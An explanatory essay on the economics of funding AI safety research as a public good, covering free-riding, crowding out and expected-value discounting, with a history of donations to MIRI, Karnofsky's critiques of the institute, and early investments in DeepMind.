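# Funding AI safety research as a public good

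## Why donors capture little of what safety research produces

AI safety research aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Researchers test systems for dangerous behaviour, for example, or study a model's inner workings to find out how it arrives at an answer. Private donors, governments and developers (the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) all pay for some of this work. If it succeeds, nearly everyone benefits, whether or not they paid. That makes safety research at least partly a public good in the economic sense, which is a reason to expect voluntary funders to pay for too little of it.

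### Two properties

A public good is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep non-payers from using it. According to Hammond's *The Economist as Social Physician*, this two-part definition comes from Richard Musgrave, while Paul Samuelson put the theory into mathematical form in a 1954 paper that used non-rivalry and gave no examples. After critics complained, Samuelson offered some in 1955, with bread as a private good and an outdoor circus and national defence as public ones. He also conceded that most of what governments provide lies between the two extremes. Safety research also lies between them.

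Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of good.

| | A provider can keep non-payers out | Nobody can keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| One person's use leaves less for others | Private good: bread, a researcher's working hours | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| One person's use leaves as much for others | Club good: a subscription journal, unpublished know-how | Public good: a stable climate, a published safety method |

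A published method for testing models is non-rival and non-excludable. A second developer can use it without taking it away from the first, and its authors cannot withdraw it once the paper is out. Know-how that a developer keeps inside the company is also non-rival, since the company would still have it after telling a competitor, but the company can decline to tell. Some safety features help sell a product. A business customer will pay more for a model that follows instructions reliably and does not leak confidential files, so the developer recovers part of the cost through the price.

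In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and partner institutions, 2025), Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues distinguish the resources that go into safety research from the knowledge it produces. Computing power, money and skilled people are rival and excludable. The knowledge is often neither, although intellectual property can restrict its use for a time. They also distinguish safety tools from the final good, a world in which AI systems do not cause disasters. A company can restrict access to a testing tool, but it cannot limit the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe to its own shareholders.

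A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to anyone other than the funder. A safety feature that customers want may have only modest spillovers, and its developer has its own reason to pay for it. When a published method lowers the risk of a disaster, nearly all of the benefit is spillover. The case for donations is therefore strongest for published work with little commercial use, and it weakens as the work gets closer to product development.

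### What a dollar returns to the person who gives it

With bread, the efficient amount is the one at which each buyer's benefit from one more loaf equals the cost of baking it. With a public good everybody consumes the same unit at once, so Samuelson added the benefits up. Society should go on providing the good until

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC,

where MB is the marginal benefit to each person (what a little more of the good is worth to them) and MC is the marginal cost.

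Suppose one more dollar of safety research produces $10 of benefit, shared equally by a million people, including the donor. The total benefit exceeds the cost, so society should spend more. But the donor gets back only $0.00001, a thousandth of a cent, so a purely selfish person gives nothing. If all million people reason this way, nobody funds the research, and they all miss the tenfold return they could have had by paying together.

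Now let the giver care about other people, and write *w* for the weight they put on a dollar of benefit to someone else, relative to a dollar of their own. Giving is worthwhile when

0.00001 + *w* × 9.99999 > 1,

which holds once *w* exceeds roughly one tenth. The size of the population hardly matters here. Ten billion people could share the same $10 and the threshold would still be about a tenth, because it depends on the ratio of the cost to the total benefit. Someone who values a stranger's gain at more than a tenth of their own will give, even though their private return is negligible.

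Donors who give some weight to strangers' benefit still fund less than Samuelson's efficient level. The best projects are funded first, so later dollars achieve less. A donor who values a stranger's benefit at one fifth of their own stops giving when a further dollar produces $5 of benefit, but the efficient level is reached only when a further dollar produces $1. The projects between those two points are worth doing but go unfunded. Donors would fund all of them only if they valued a stranger's benefit as highly as their own.

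It is hard to charge people what safety research is worth to them, because they can understate that value and hope that others pay. Samuelson identified this problem with public goods in 1954. Enjoying a good that others pay for without paying oneself is called free-riding. Cullity, in *The Free Rider Problem*, lists the conditions that produce it: a person's benefit depends mainly on what others contribute, their own contribution costs them more than it brings them, and their decision has little influence on what others decide. Cullity adds that the problem can exist without any free riders, when the incentive to free-ride is so strong that nobody produces the good, leaving nothing to free-ride on.

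These conditions depend heavily on the number of people involved. David Hume, whom Cullity quotes, observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, since each can see that the project fails if either drops out. He thought a thousand people could not, because each would "lay the whole burden on others". In a small group, a member may find paying worthwhile whatever anyone else does. Mancur Olson, an economist who studied collective action, called a group with such a member privileged, and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may be in this position in AI safety. In the example above, a government that counts only benefits to its own citizens breaks even on the $1 if they make up 100,000 of the million beneficiaries.

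The typical safety donor is probably giving for the sake of other people and expects nothing back. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the long-run effects of AI, argues that people with moral motives still have a reason to let others pay. Many people want the risk of human extinction to fall for reasons unrelated to their own survival, and each of them gets what they want when someone else pays. In one of Forethought's illustrations, a million people each value a shared good a thousandth as much as a private indulgence. Acting alone, each buys the indulgence. If all of them switched, each would see a million times as much of the shared good, worth a thousand times what they gave up, but each would still prefer that the others switch while they did not. Forethought adds a qualification that weakens the conclusion for real donors.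 If people set aside a fixed share of their money for good causes whatever the price, an agreement that makes each dollar achieve more will not make them give more dollars.

### Crowding out and warm glow

When several people give to the same public good, each person's gift affects how much the others want to give. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) sets out the standard model. Each person cares only about their own consumption and the total amount of the public good, regardless of who pays for it, and treats everyone else's gifts as fixed when choosing their own.

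Two imaginary donors, Ana with $100 million and Ben with $80 million, illustrate this. Each wants total research funding to equal half the sum of their own wealth and everyone else's gifts, and each makes up any shortfall. The figures below follow from that rule and are in millions of dollars.

| Situation | Ana gives | Ben gives | Others give | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben alone | 40 | 20 | 0 | 60 |
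| $10 million moves from Ana to Ben | 30 | 30 | 0 | 60 |
| A government taxes each by $10 million and spends it on the research | 30 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| An outside funder adds $30 million | 30 | 10 | 30 | 70 |
| An outside funder adds $200 million | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |

The transfer in the second row changes who gives but not the total. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the literature that grew out of the 1986 paper, proves that this holds for any redistribution among people who give, provided that nobody loses so much that they would stop giving. The tax in the third row also leaves the total unchanged. Ana and Ben each cut their gifts by exactly the amount they are taxed, so public money crowds out private money dollar for dollar. Crowding out is the fall in one donor's giving caused by another's gift to the same good. *Twenty surprising years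 of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists other odd results from the 1986 paper. Givers with identical preferences end up with identical private consumption however unequal their incomes, as Ana and Ben do at $60 million each. Equalising incomes can also reduce the supply of the good. If Ana owned the whole $180 million, she would give $90 million, compared with the $60 million that she and Ben give together.

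The bottom rows matter most for a field that a large funder enters. New money from outside raises the total, because it adds to what the group has to spend, but by much less than the amount given. The $30 million gift adds only $10 million, so its counterfactual effect, the difference it makes compared with no gift, is a third of its size. With 99 such donors instead of two, an outside dollar would add one cent. A gift large enough that Ana and Ben stop giving adds a larger share of its value. A $200 million gift adds $140 million, because once they stop, there is no private giving left to displace. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of university lecture notes, derives the corresponding result for taxes, which have an effect only once they push private giving to zero.

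In the model, Ana and Ben consume the money they withhold, but a real donor might send it to another safety organisation. Faias and colleagues describe work by Richard Cornes and Jun-ichi Itaya on several public goods at once. Suppose one donor gives to good A, another to good B, and a third to both. If income moves from the A donor to the B donor, the A donor gives less and the B donor gives more. The third donor then shifts money from B to A until both totals return to their original levels. One donor who supports both goods is enough to connect the two budgets, so a funder cannot judge the effect of a grant by looking only at the organisation that receives it.

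Faias and colleagues credit the economist James Andreoni with showing that, in the pure model of public goods, only the richest potential contributor gives when there are many of them. Andreoni took this as a sign that the model poorly describes real charities such as National Public Radio and the American Red Cross, which have many small donors. He proposed that people also value their own act of giving. *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods* (Andreoni, 1990) mentions social pressure, guilt, sympathy and a "warm glow" as motives. A donor with such a motive does not regard someone else's gift as a perfect substitute for their own, so crowding out is incomplete. Andreoni found this prediction consistent with observed patterns of giving.

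If warm glow is the only motive, Ana and Ben keep giving $60 million whatever anyone else does, and the outside funder's $30 million raises the total to $90 million. In the pure model, the total reaches $70 million. Real donors presumably fall somewhere between, and Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017) stress in *Why Do People Give?* that the best fundraising design depends on the mix of motives. Safety donors, at least those who choose causes by where a dollar does the most good, could plausibly be closer to the pure model than the average supporter of public radio, but that is a guess about their psychology.

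Both models also assume that Ana and Ben know exactly what the research is worth, so they learn nothing from a large gift. A donor who is unsure about an organisation may read a big funder's grant as a sign of quality and give more, but a refusal could scare the same donor off. Uncertainty can change the theory's predictions even without such signals. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information about themselves, crowding out can be less than one-for-one, exactly one-for-one, or more.

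### Sums, weakest links and best shots

The story of Ana and Ben assumes that the outcome depends on the sum of their gifts, so a dollar from either has the same effect. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian calls this case total effort and describes two others for systems that many people maintain. In the weakest-link case, the outcome depends on the smallest contribution, and in the best-shot case, it depends on the largest.

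If three developers put 2, 5 and 9 units of effort into safety, total effort is 16, the weakest link is 2 and the best shot is 9. One more unit at the most careful developer raises the total to 17 and the best shot to 10, but leaves the weakest link at 2. The same unit at the least careful developer raises the total to 17 and the weakest link to 3, but leaves the best shot at 9. Two donors with the same aim and budget should therefore fund quite different things if they disagree about whether safety depends on the total, the weakest link or the best shot.

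Blomquist and colleagues match each case to kinds of safety work. They class fundamental technical advances as best shots, because only one group has to succeed for everyone to be able to use the result. Their examples are formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, and methods that make a system robust to unusual inputs. Basic safeguards and monitoring are weakest-link goods, because an unsafe system in one country can harm all the others, much as a disease outbreak can. They place the joint development of standards for assessing models under total effort, comparing it to the phase-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That last match is less convincing, because they also worry that developers will move to places with lighter rules. If one such place is enough to spoil the outcome, standards look more like a weakest link.

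The best-shot case is the most convenient for donors, since it lets them concentrate money on a few strong teams. Funding a second or third team still raises the chance of at least one success, because nobody knows beforehand which team will have the breakthrough. The weakest-link case is harder for philanthropy, because the least careful developer may be a company that has no interest in a grant and would not change its conduct for one. Discovering a safety method is a best-shot problem, but getting every developer to use it is a weakest-link problem, so a donor may pay for a brilliant result that is never applied to the one system where it was needed.

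### Where the public-good framing runs into trouble

Blomquist and colleagues see several advantages in calling AI safety a global public good. The framing explains why markets may supply too little safety, since individual companies bear the costs of safety measures and cannot collect most of the benefits, and it gives governments a reason to spend public money on it. It also supports coordination between countries, each of which would otherwise be tempted to wait for the others, and points to working precedents in climate policy and public health. Blomquist and colleagues note that such goods often begin as national efforts. For example, the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant first led to changes in American practice and only later influenced international standards.

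They list at least as many difficulties with treating safety as a public good. If safety is everyone's responsibility, the leading developers and their host states, which have the most power to make systems safe, may find it easier to avoid their own responsibility. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements written by the leaders will slow down their own use of AI. Companies might also spend less on safety if others expect them to pay for every advance and then share it, in which case the framing would worsen the shortage of safety work.

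The hardest difficulty is that research that makes AI systems safer often makes them more capable too, which Blomquist and colleagues call the safety-capability paradox. A better understanding of a model's inner workings, for example, helps people both oversee it and build a stronger one. They consider testing protocols, incident-response plans and shutdown mechanisms fairly separable from capability, but not technical alignment research (work on making systems pursue the goals people intend) or methods for supervising systems on tasks that people find hard to check. Openly publishing this less separable work spreads the safety benefit and possibly the danger as well, and rival states will hesitate to share it. The overlap also encourages safety-washing, the paper's term for describing ordinary capability work in the language of safety.

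The paper is a conceptual analysis, presented as a research agenda without specific policy proposals. Its analogy with climate and health makes underprovision plausible but does not measure the shortfall, which economists have approached separately with models of optimal spending. Companies may still spend some money on safety, because a developer whose product causes a disaster stands to lose customers and perhaps the whole business. Economists have also modeled how far such private incentives go.

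### Three separate problems

The example of the dollar that produces $10 illustrates one difficulty facing funders of safety research and assumes away two others. The three are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

In the example, people give too little because of their incentives, and they would do so even if everyone knew precisely what each project would achieve. Taxes address this by compelling people to contribute. Other arrangements make one person's gift conditional on gifts from others, so nobody has to fear paying alone.

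Donors also struggle to judge quality. People who buy bread can judge the baker by eating it, but people who fund safety research benefit, if at all, from a disaster that does not happen, and meanwhile have trouble telling good research from bad. Suppose that half of the organisations asking for money produce $10 of benefit per dollar, the other half produce nothing, and donors cannot tell which are which. The expected benefit of a dollar falls from $10 to $5, so a gift is worthwhile only to donors who value strangers' welfare at least a fifth as much as their own, rather than a tenth. Some generous people will therefore stop giving, and the rest will send half their money to organisations that achieve nothing, a share that greater generosity would not reduce.

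Investors in AI development can earn a return because developers can refuse service to anyone who does not pay, while much of the risk from a dangerous system falls on people who own no shares. This imbalance would remain even if donors gave generously and chose perfectly, because their gifts do not lower the return on building more powerful systems. The gifts may even raise that return. When donor-funded safety research also makes a product more reliable, developers can sell that reliability, which gives investors another reason to fund development.

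## Small donors and an institute hard to see into, 2000 to 2018

For most of the 2000s, donors who wanted to fund AI safety research had few options besides the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its co-founder and best-known researcher, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would by default be a catastrophe for them. The institute hoped to work out the theory of a "friendly" AI, one whose goals agree with human values, before anybody built an unfriendly one. It had no product to sell and few academic publications, so donors had very little evidence for judging the quality of its work.

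### What the tax filings showed

American charities file a public return with the tax authority every year. In 2011 a reader of LessWrong, an online forum that the institute had founded, worked through the returns for 2002 to 2009 and posted the results as *SIAI* (2011), named after the institute's initials at the time. At the end of 2004 the institute held only about $32,000, and until 2005 it paid Yudkowsky through research grants. Donations rose from 2006, when a few rich people began to give. In 2007 Peter Thiel, an investor and co-founder of PayPal, gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. The author found that large donors supplied most of the revenue, having expected many small gifts from enthusiasts. Small donors also gave, but in 2011 the total on the institute's Facebook fundraising page was $9,606.

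Income exceeded spending in every year except 2008, and the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, made a surplus in 2010. But the institute's savings would not have covered a year of its work, and the bookkeeping had gaps. The 2006 return opens with a balance of $95,105, but the previous year's figures imply $165,284. The author suspected that the institute had left some programme spending out of its 2005 accounts, and concluded that no money was missing. The institute did report a theft of $118,803 in 2009.

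None of this put the author off, and they decided to donate more than they had pledged. They also remarked that donors can learn only so much from tax documents, and asked how donors would ever verify the value of the core research. A tax return lists researchers' pay and conference costs, but it doesn't show whether a theory of friendly AI is correct.

### Questions to the staff and to a donor

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, a charity evaluator best known for recommending health charities in poor countries. In a post on its site, GiveWell (2010), he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and deserved serious discussion, but that he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. Early the next year he interviewed the institute's staff and published his notes.

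The staff put their costs at about $500,000 a year and the past year's income at $500,000 to $700,000, of which $250,000 came from Thiel. Full-time employees earned between $36,000 and $80,000, and a programme for visiting fellows cost $15,000 a month. When Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more work, the staff said they had no immediate plans for more funding. They were thinking about better living and working quarters, and said a project to build a friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year, but for now they were still laying the groundwork. This answer probably mattered more to a prospective donor than anything in the accounts, because a gift has no counterfactual effect until the organisation can use it.

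Karnofsky gathered that the institute was not asking for new donors, but he still wanted to know whether existing donors should keep giving. He accepted many of the institute's controversial premises but could not tell whether it had the right team. He therefore asked for achievements that many people attempt and few manage, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions like speech recognition or translation software. The staff said they were trying to publish more in academic journals. They were less sure about inventions, because releasing knowledge that helps people build general AI could work directly against their mission.

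In May 2011 Karnofsky put similar questions to Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and co-founder of Skype who had become a donor and, with Edwin Evans, had offered to match other people's gifts. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited the transcript together. Tallinn put the probability that an AI disaster would kill humanity in double digits. He compared his position to that of a terminally ill patient, who looks for a cure without asking whether the search will yield saleable by-products. Karnofsky thought that designing safety tools so early was like designing Facebook before the internet existed. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, took part in the call and doubted that the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI would apply to what happened. Tallinn agreed with the staff that they seemed to have enough money for what they were doing, but he wanted them to think about how they could use more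 of it to scale up the search for answers.

### Why people trust nonprofits with work they cannot inspect

*The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), by the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, offers an explanation for why people give money to an organisation whose work they cannot easily check. Suppose someone pays a company to deliver food to hungry people on another continent. The buyer will not be there when it arrives, so the company could deliver less than it promised and pass the savings to its shareholders. Hansmann used the term "contract failure" for situations like this, where the buyer cannot check whether the seller has kept the bargain. A nonprofit may earn a surplus and pay salaries, but the law forbids it to distribute the surplus to the people who control it. Those people therefore gain less from cheating, which gives a buyer who cannot check a reason to prefer a nonprofit.

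Hansmann applied the same reasoning to donations for public goods. A listener can hear whether a radio station's programmes are good, but cannot tell whether their $50 paid for more of them or replaced money the station would have had anyway.

The ban on distributing profits removes one motive for shortchanging donors, but it does not make managers competent, and it did not prevent the 2009 theft. It also does not ensure that the researchers are working on the right problem, which was Karnofsky's main worry.

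Publication normally fills part of this gap. A donor who cannot follow a proof can still find out what mathematicians think of it. When researchers withhold a result because it might help someone build a dangerous system, the donor cannot get that opinion either. From outside, a group that has found something too dangerous to publish looks the same as a group that has found nothing. Donors then have to trust the researchers' ability as well as their honesty, and Hansmann's argument applies only to honesty.

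### Discounting an estimate that might be wrong

Some supporters of the institute thought none of this mattered much. They argued that if its work had even a tiny chance of preventing human extinction, the expected benefit would still exceed that of any ordinary charity. Karnofsky answered this kind of argument in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He began by pointing out that most people would trust 200 restaurant reviews averaging 4.75 stars over three averaging 5, because three reviews are weak evidence that a restaurant is exceptional.

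The same idea works for charities. A donor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution for how much good a gift of this kind usually does. Someone then produces an estimate for one particular charity. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve (the normal distribution), the donor's best guess after seeing the estimate is

posterior mean = prior mean + (estimate − prior mean) × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance),

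where the variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. Amodei worked out the derivation for GiveWell. The fraction at the end is the share of the surprising news that the donor should believe.

Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, in any unit of good per dollar, and the estimate is 100.

| Standard deviation of the error | Posterior mean |
|---|---|
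| 1 | 50.5 |
| 3 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 1.98 |
| 30 | 1.11 |

With an error of 30, the donor should think the speculative charity barely better than average, even though its estimate is a hundred times the average. A well-documented charity with an estimate of only 3 and an error of 0.5 has a posterior mean of 2.6, more than twice as high. The speculative charity would overtake it only if someone could reduce the error in its estimate to below about 8.

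Karnofsky used the formula against Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people by magic. A naive calculation favors paying, because however small the probability that the threat is real, the stranger can name a number of people large enough to outweigh it. But if the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a claim of size *X* has an error of the same size, the posterior mean is *X*/(*X*² + 1), which shrinks as *X* grows beyond 1. It is about 0.1 for a claim of 10 and 0.01 for a claim of 100.

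GiveWell pointed out that donors who take estimates literally also reward secrecy. A charity that discloses its operations may reveal that it achieves less than the theory predicted, so it does better by announcing an ambitious goal and withholding the details.

In a related error, donors who compare many charities and pick the one with the highest estimate tend to overestimate its value. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) explains this and credits James Smith and Robert Winkler with the first formal account, in 2006. If ten charities are all worth exactly 1, and the estimates are unbiased with errors that have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will average about 2.5, so a donor who picks that charity will usually be disappointed.

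### What the discount depends on

The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of the charity adviser Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that donors should adjust estimates towards a prior, but disagreed about its shape. Many quantities, or their logarithms, roughly follow a bell curve, but he held that the cases with extreme stakes do not.

The shape of the prior can change the answer a great deal. If the estimate is still 100 with an error of 30, but one charity in a thousand really is worth 100 while the other 999 follow the old bell curve, then a rare charity is about 230 times as likely as an ordinary one to produce that estimate. The donor should now put the chance of having found a rare one at roughly 19 percent, and the posterior mean rises from 1.11 to almost 20. Little of this increase comes from the new prior's wider spread, since a bell curve with the same mean and variance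 would give only 2.3. The result depends mainly on whether exceptional charities exist and how rare they are, which the formula cannot determine.

Another commenter, David Barry, tested how the spread in charities' cost-effectiveness affects a model like Karnofsky's. He started from an estimate that treating a parasitic disease saves a life for $100, and assumed that this figure came from the top 5 percent of charities in the field. The typical charity then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95 percent differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, and for about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

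Karnofsky conceded that he could not write down his own prior. He preferred to state his intuition openly, because a formula that leaves out most of what a person knows may do worse than their gut, though he recognised that gut feeling can be an excuse to believe what one likes. Coverage Critic goes further and rejects expressing all uncertainty as precise probabilities. The discount is best taken as a warning about thin evidence. It gives a donor good reason to reject the claim that "any chance is enough", but it cannot show that a speculative organisation is mediocre.

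### Karnofsky's case against donating

*Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) added specific complaints to this general scepticism. The post became LessWrong's most-upvoted article up to that time, according to the Alignment Forum's page *Holden Karnofsky*.

Karnofsky had three objections to the research programme. First, the institute wanted to create an extremely powerful machine with provably friendly goals. He thought such a machine would turn out badly more than 90 percent of the time, even if a hundred brilliant people had checked the proof, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. Second, he thought the institute had ignored a safer design, in which an advanced AI reports which action would be best and leaves the action to people, much as Google Maps displays the best route but does not drive the car. By encouraging work on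 agents, which carry out the action themselves, the institute might be raising the risk it wanted to lower. Third, he thought there was a more than 90 percent chance that the existing theory of friendliness would be irrelevant by the time anyone could build such a machine. These percentages were personal judgments, and he admitted that he had no tight argument for them. But if he was even partly right about the tool design, a gift to the institute might do harm instead of just being wasted.

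The rest of the post was about the organisation. The theft equalled about 22 percent of the 2009 budget of $541,080, and Karnofsky took it as a sign of a serious failure in hiring or internal controls. The staff published little, and seemed to him to spend most of their time writing blog posts and teaching people to reason better. He thought they considered themselves unusually rational but lacked the achievements to support that belief. He saw no clear targets by which outsiders could hold them to account.

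Some supporters said that a tiny chance was enough, but Karnofsky replied that the institute's leading figures rejected that argument too. He advised donors to withhold their money because the prospect of losing it might make the institute improve. He said those who cared about the risk of extinction could pay into a donor-advised fund, an account that holds money for later grants, and wait for better organisations to appear. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, had already discussed in a 2009 post where money for safe AI should go.

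### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, executive director since November 2011, had read a draft and agreed with much of it. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially those about past competence, or wrong in ways that the institute had never explained clearly in writing. In a comment under Karnofsky's post, he wrote that he had arrived to find hardly any peer-reviewed papers, no strategic plan, no working donor database, and so little attention to the bank accounts that the theft had gone on for some time before anyone noticed. He dated the theft to 2010 and reported court judgments for the return of much of the money. As an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. When it was suggested that the repairs could not have happened without more funding, he answered that most of them cost very little and came straight from a beginner's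 guide to running a nonprofit, though he thought money had since become the main constraint.

Muehlhauser conceded less about the research. In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), he denied that the institute was betting on one theory. He said it wanted to train specialists who could foresee how a mathematical design would affect the things people value, and who would notice when a line of work had become obsolete. In a separate reply about tool AI, Yudkowsky argued that tools have hidden dangers of their own and that finding them would require the same specialists. Muehlhauser added that if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent, which makes the choice of design a weakest-link problem.

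Karnofsky was not persuaded. He answered that a group with a narrow task can name its deliverables and be compared with others attempting the same thing, while a broad mission gives outsiders less to check, so they need more confidence in the people. Muehlhauser also compared the institute favourably with the handful of other groups working on AI risk, whereas Karnofsky compared it with every organisation that asks for donations. Donors who have already decided to spend a fixed sum on AI risk should probably use Muehlhauser's comparison, and those who have not should use Karnofsky's, provided that both can save the money for later.

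### A sceptic becomes a funder

Karnofsky kept talking to the institute. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he asked who was doing what, and Muehlhauser described the staff's tasks. Few $100 donors could have had that meeting. Open Philanthropy is a grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and has drawn most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky led it when it took up AI risk as a cause.

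Karnofsky (2016) recalled that for some time he had thought his main disagreement with MIRI's supporters was about how to treat tiny chances of enormous benefits, because most of the supporters he met based their case on such chances. By 2016 he had come to regard risks from advanced AI as an outstanding cause for philanthropy, but that did not settle whether MIRI was a good way to pursue it.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite strong reservations about the relevance of MIRI's research and the amount of progress it had made. Those reservations came from reviews of MIRI's papers by Open Philanthropy's technical advisers and several outside academics. Open Philanthropy compared the work to what a bright graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. Its published reasons for making the grant anyway were that its technical judgment could be wrong,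 that it wanted more people and approaches in the field, that MIRI might improve, and that MIRI had been early in pointing out the problem of giving AI systems the right goals.

A year later Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. A machine-learning researcher it rated highly had since given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Open Philanthropy had also made other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach above all others.

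### Non-disclosure by default

In November 2018 Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as director, announced that MIRI would not publish most of its new research. It would release results only by deliberate decision, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares feared that some findings would help developers build powerful systems sooner. He also wanted researchers to be able to follow an idea without working out at every step whether it was safe to share.

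Both reasons are coherent, and the safety-capability paradox makes the fear behind the first one hard to dismiss. But the lack of disclosure made it harder for donors to judge MIRI's work. Larks, the pseudonymous author of a yearly review of AI safety organisations, had given to MIRI for many years and admired its work. In December 2018 Larks declined to give again, citing the lack of disclosure, and also noted that MIRI already had a large budget and reserves.

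Other donors kept giving. MIRI's fundraiser at the end of 2018 raised about $950,000 from some 350 people. A similar number of donors had given about $2.5 million the year before, but that total included very large gifts from people who had profited from the cryptocurrency boom, so the drop cannot be attributed to the policy. Open Philanthropy, which could ask questions in private, granted MIRI about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020.

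In December 2020 MIRI announced that the research it had begun in 2017, much of it undisclosed, had largely failed, and that it was looking for a new strategy. Outsiders still could not examine the work, so a donor who gave in 2018 could not judge whether the project had been a good bet at the time.

### Signs a donor can read from outside

In 2011 Karnofsky asked for past achievement, the obvious thing to look for, but the achievement that mattered for the institute was decades away. The substitutes he proposed, such as translation software, would have shown technical skill, but they were also ordinary AI development, which the institute wanted to avoid speeding up. A team that works to impress donors may drift towards whatever impresses them. A subtler bias, which Karnofsky noted, is that people judge a new venture by the organisations whose accomplishments they know, and those are mostly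 the successful ones.

Outside review avoids some of this, if the work is available to review, but MIRI's experience suggests that the results can be noisy. Within about a year of a scathing summary, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a grant more than seven times as large as its previous one. A main reason was one researcher's favourable opinion of one line of work. That researcher was already interested in AI safety, which may have made the assessment better informed or more generous. A financial audit is easier and might have helped with the theft, but it could not have settled whether tool AI is safe. A commenter under Muehlhauser's reply could find no outside audit of the institute's accounts, and passed on an accounting student's advice never to donate without one.

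Karnofsky counted Muehlhauser's frankness in the institute's favour, as evidence that the new leadership recognised its problems and would work on them. The inference seems fair, but Muehlhauser was mostly describing failings that predated him, and a new director looks better when the old arrangements look worse. It is harder to admit that one's own current plan has failed, as MIRI did in 2020. If donors reward organisations for admitting failures, organisations will learn to do so, probably starting with failures that are safely in the past.

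The remaining evidence was the choices of other funders, and in 2011 the staff cited Thiel and Tallinn. Karnofsky doubted that Thiel shared the staff's views, since Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general and might have been paying for the Summit. Tallinn vouched for the team's intelligence, but Karnofsky and Tallinn's transcript opens with Tallinn admitting that he knew little about its research output. He valued the institute most for having pointed out the problem.

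Endorsements are most informative when the endorsers formed their opinions independently. In the example with an estimate of 100, averaging four independent estimates, each with an error of 30, would reduce the error to 15 and raise the posterior mean from 1.11 to 1.44. If three of the four donors had copied the first, the mean would stay at 1.11, and a newcomer reading the list of names could not tell the difference.

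## Gifts to and stakes in DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, since 2009

In August 2009 the machine-learning researcher Shane Legg published a blog post, *Funding safe AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Legg's impression, as an outsider, was that the Singularity Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system could produce anything safe. He thought betting on one tightly constrained project would almost certainly fail. He suggested a parent organisation run like a venture capital firm, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and pick up new ones. General ideas about safety would develop in the background. Once a team started to make serious progress, the effort would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

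That last step depends on who controls the team at that point. A parent company can tell the successful team to stop adding capability and work on safety. A funder with a small share can do little more than refuse to invest more, and a team visibly close to AGI would presumably find plenty of other investors.

Nobody set up quite the organisation Legg described, but several rich people who worried about AI put money into individual developers, including DeepMind, which Legg co-founded the following year. They hoped to gain some influence over the developers. If they did, a stake in a developer could do more for safety than the same sum given to MIRI, which had no powerful systems of its own to make safe. But the money would also help pay to build such systems.

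### DeepMind

Legg founded DeepMind, a London company, with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis and Legg used the Singularity Summit to pitch the company to Peter Thiel, who became its biggest early investor. Jaan Tallinn has said that his investment fund skipped the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He also sat on the board, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. In that 2023 interview, Tallinn said he had wanted to "displace money that doesn't care". He had put more than $100 million into over 100 startups, hoping to steer AI towards safety. Elon Musk, another early investor in DeepMind, said in 2014 that he wanted to keep an eye on AI and was not seeking a return.

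Google bought DeepMind in 2014. The founders got Google to promise an ethics board as part of the deal, but Google never announced who sat on it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it changed any decision. The early investors lost whatever formal influence they had when they sold their shares, and an owner of 1 percent cannot block a sale.

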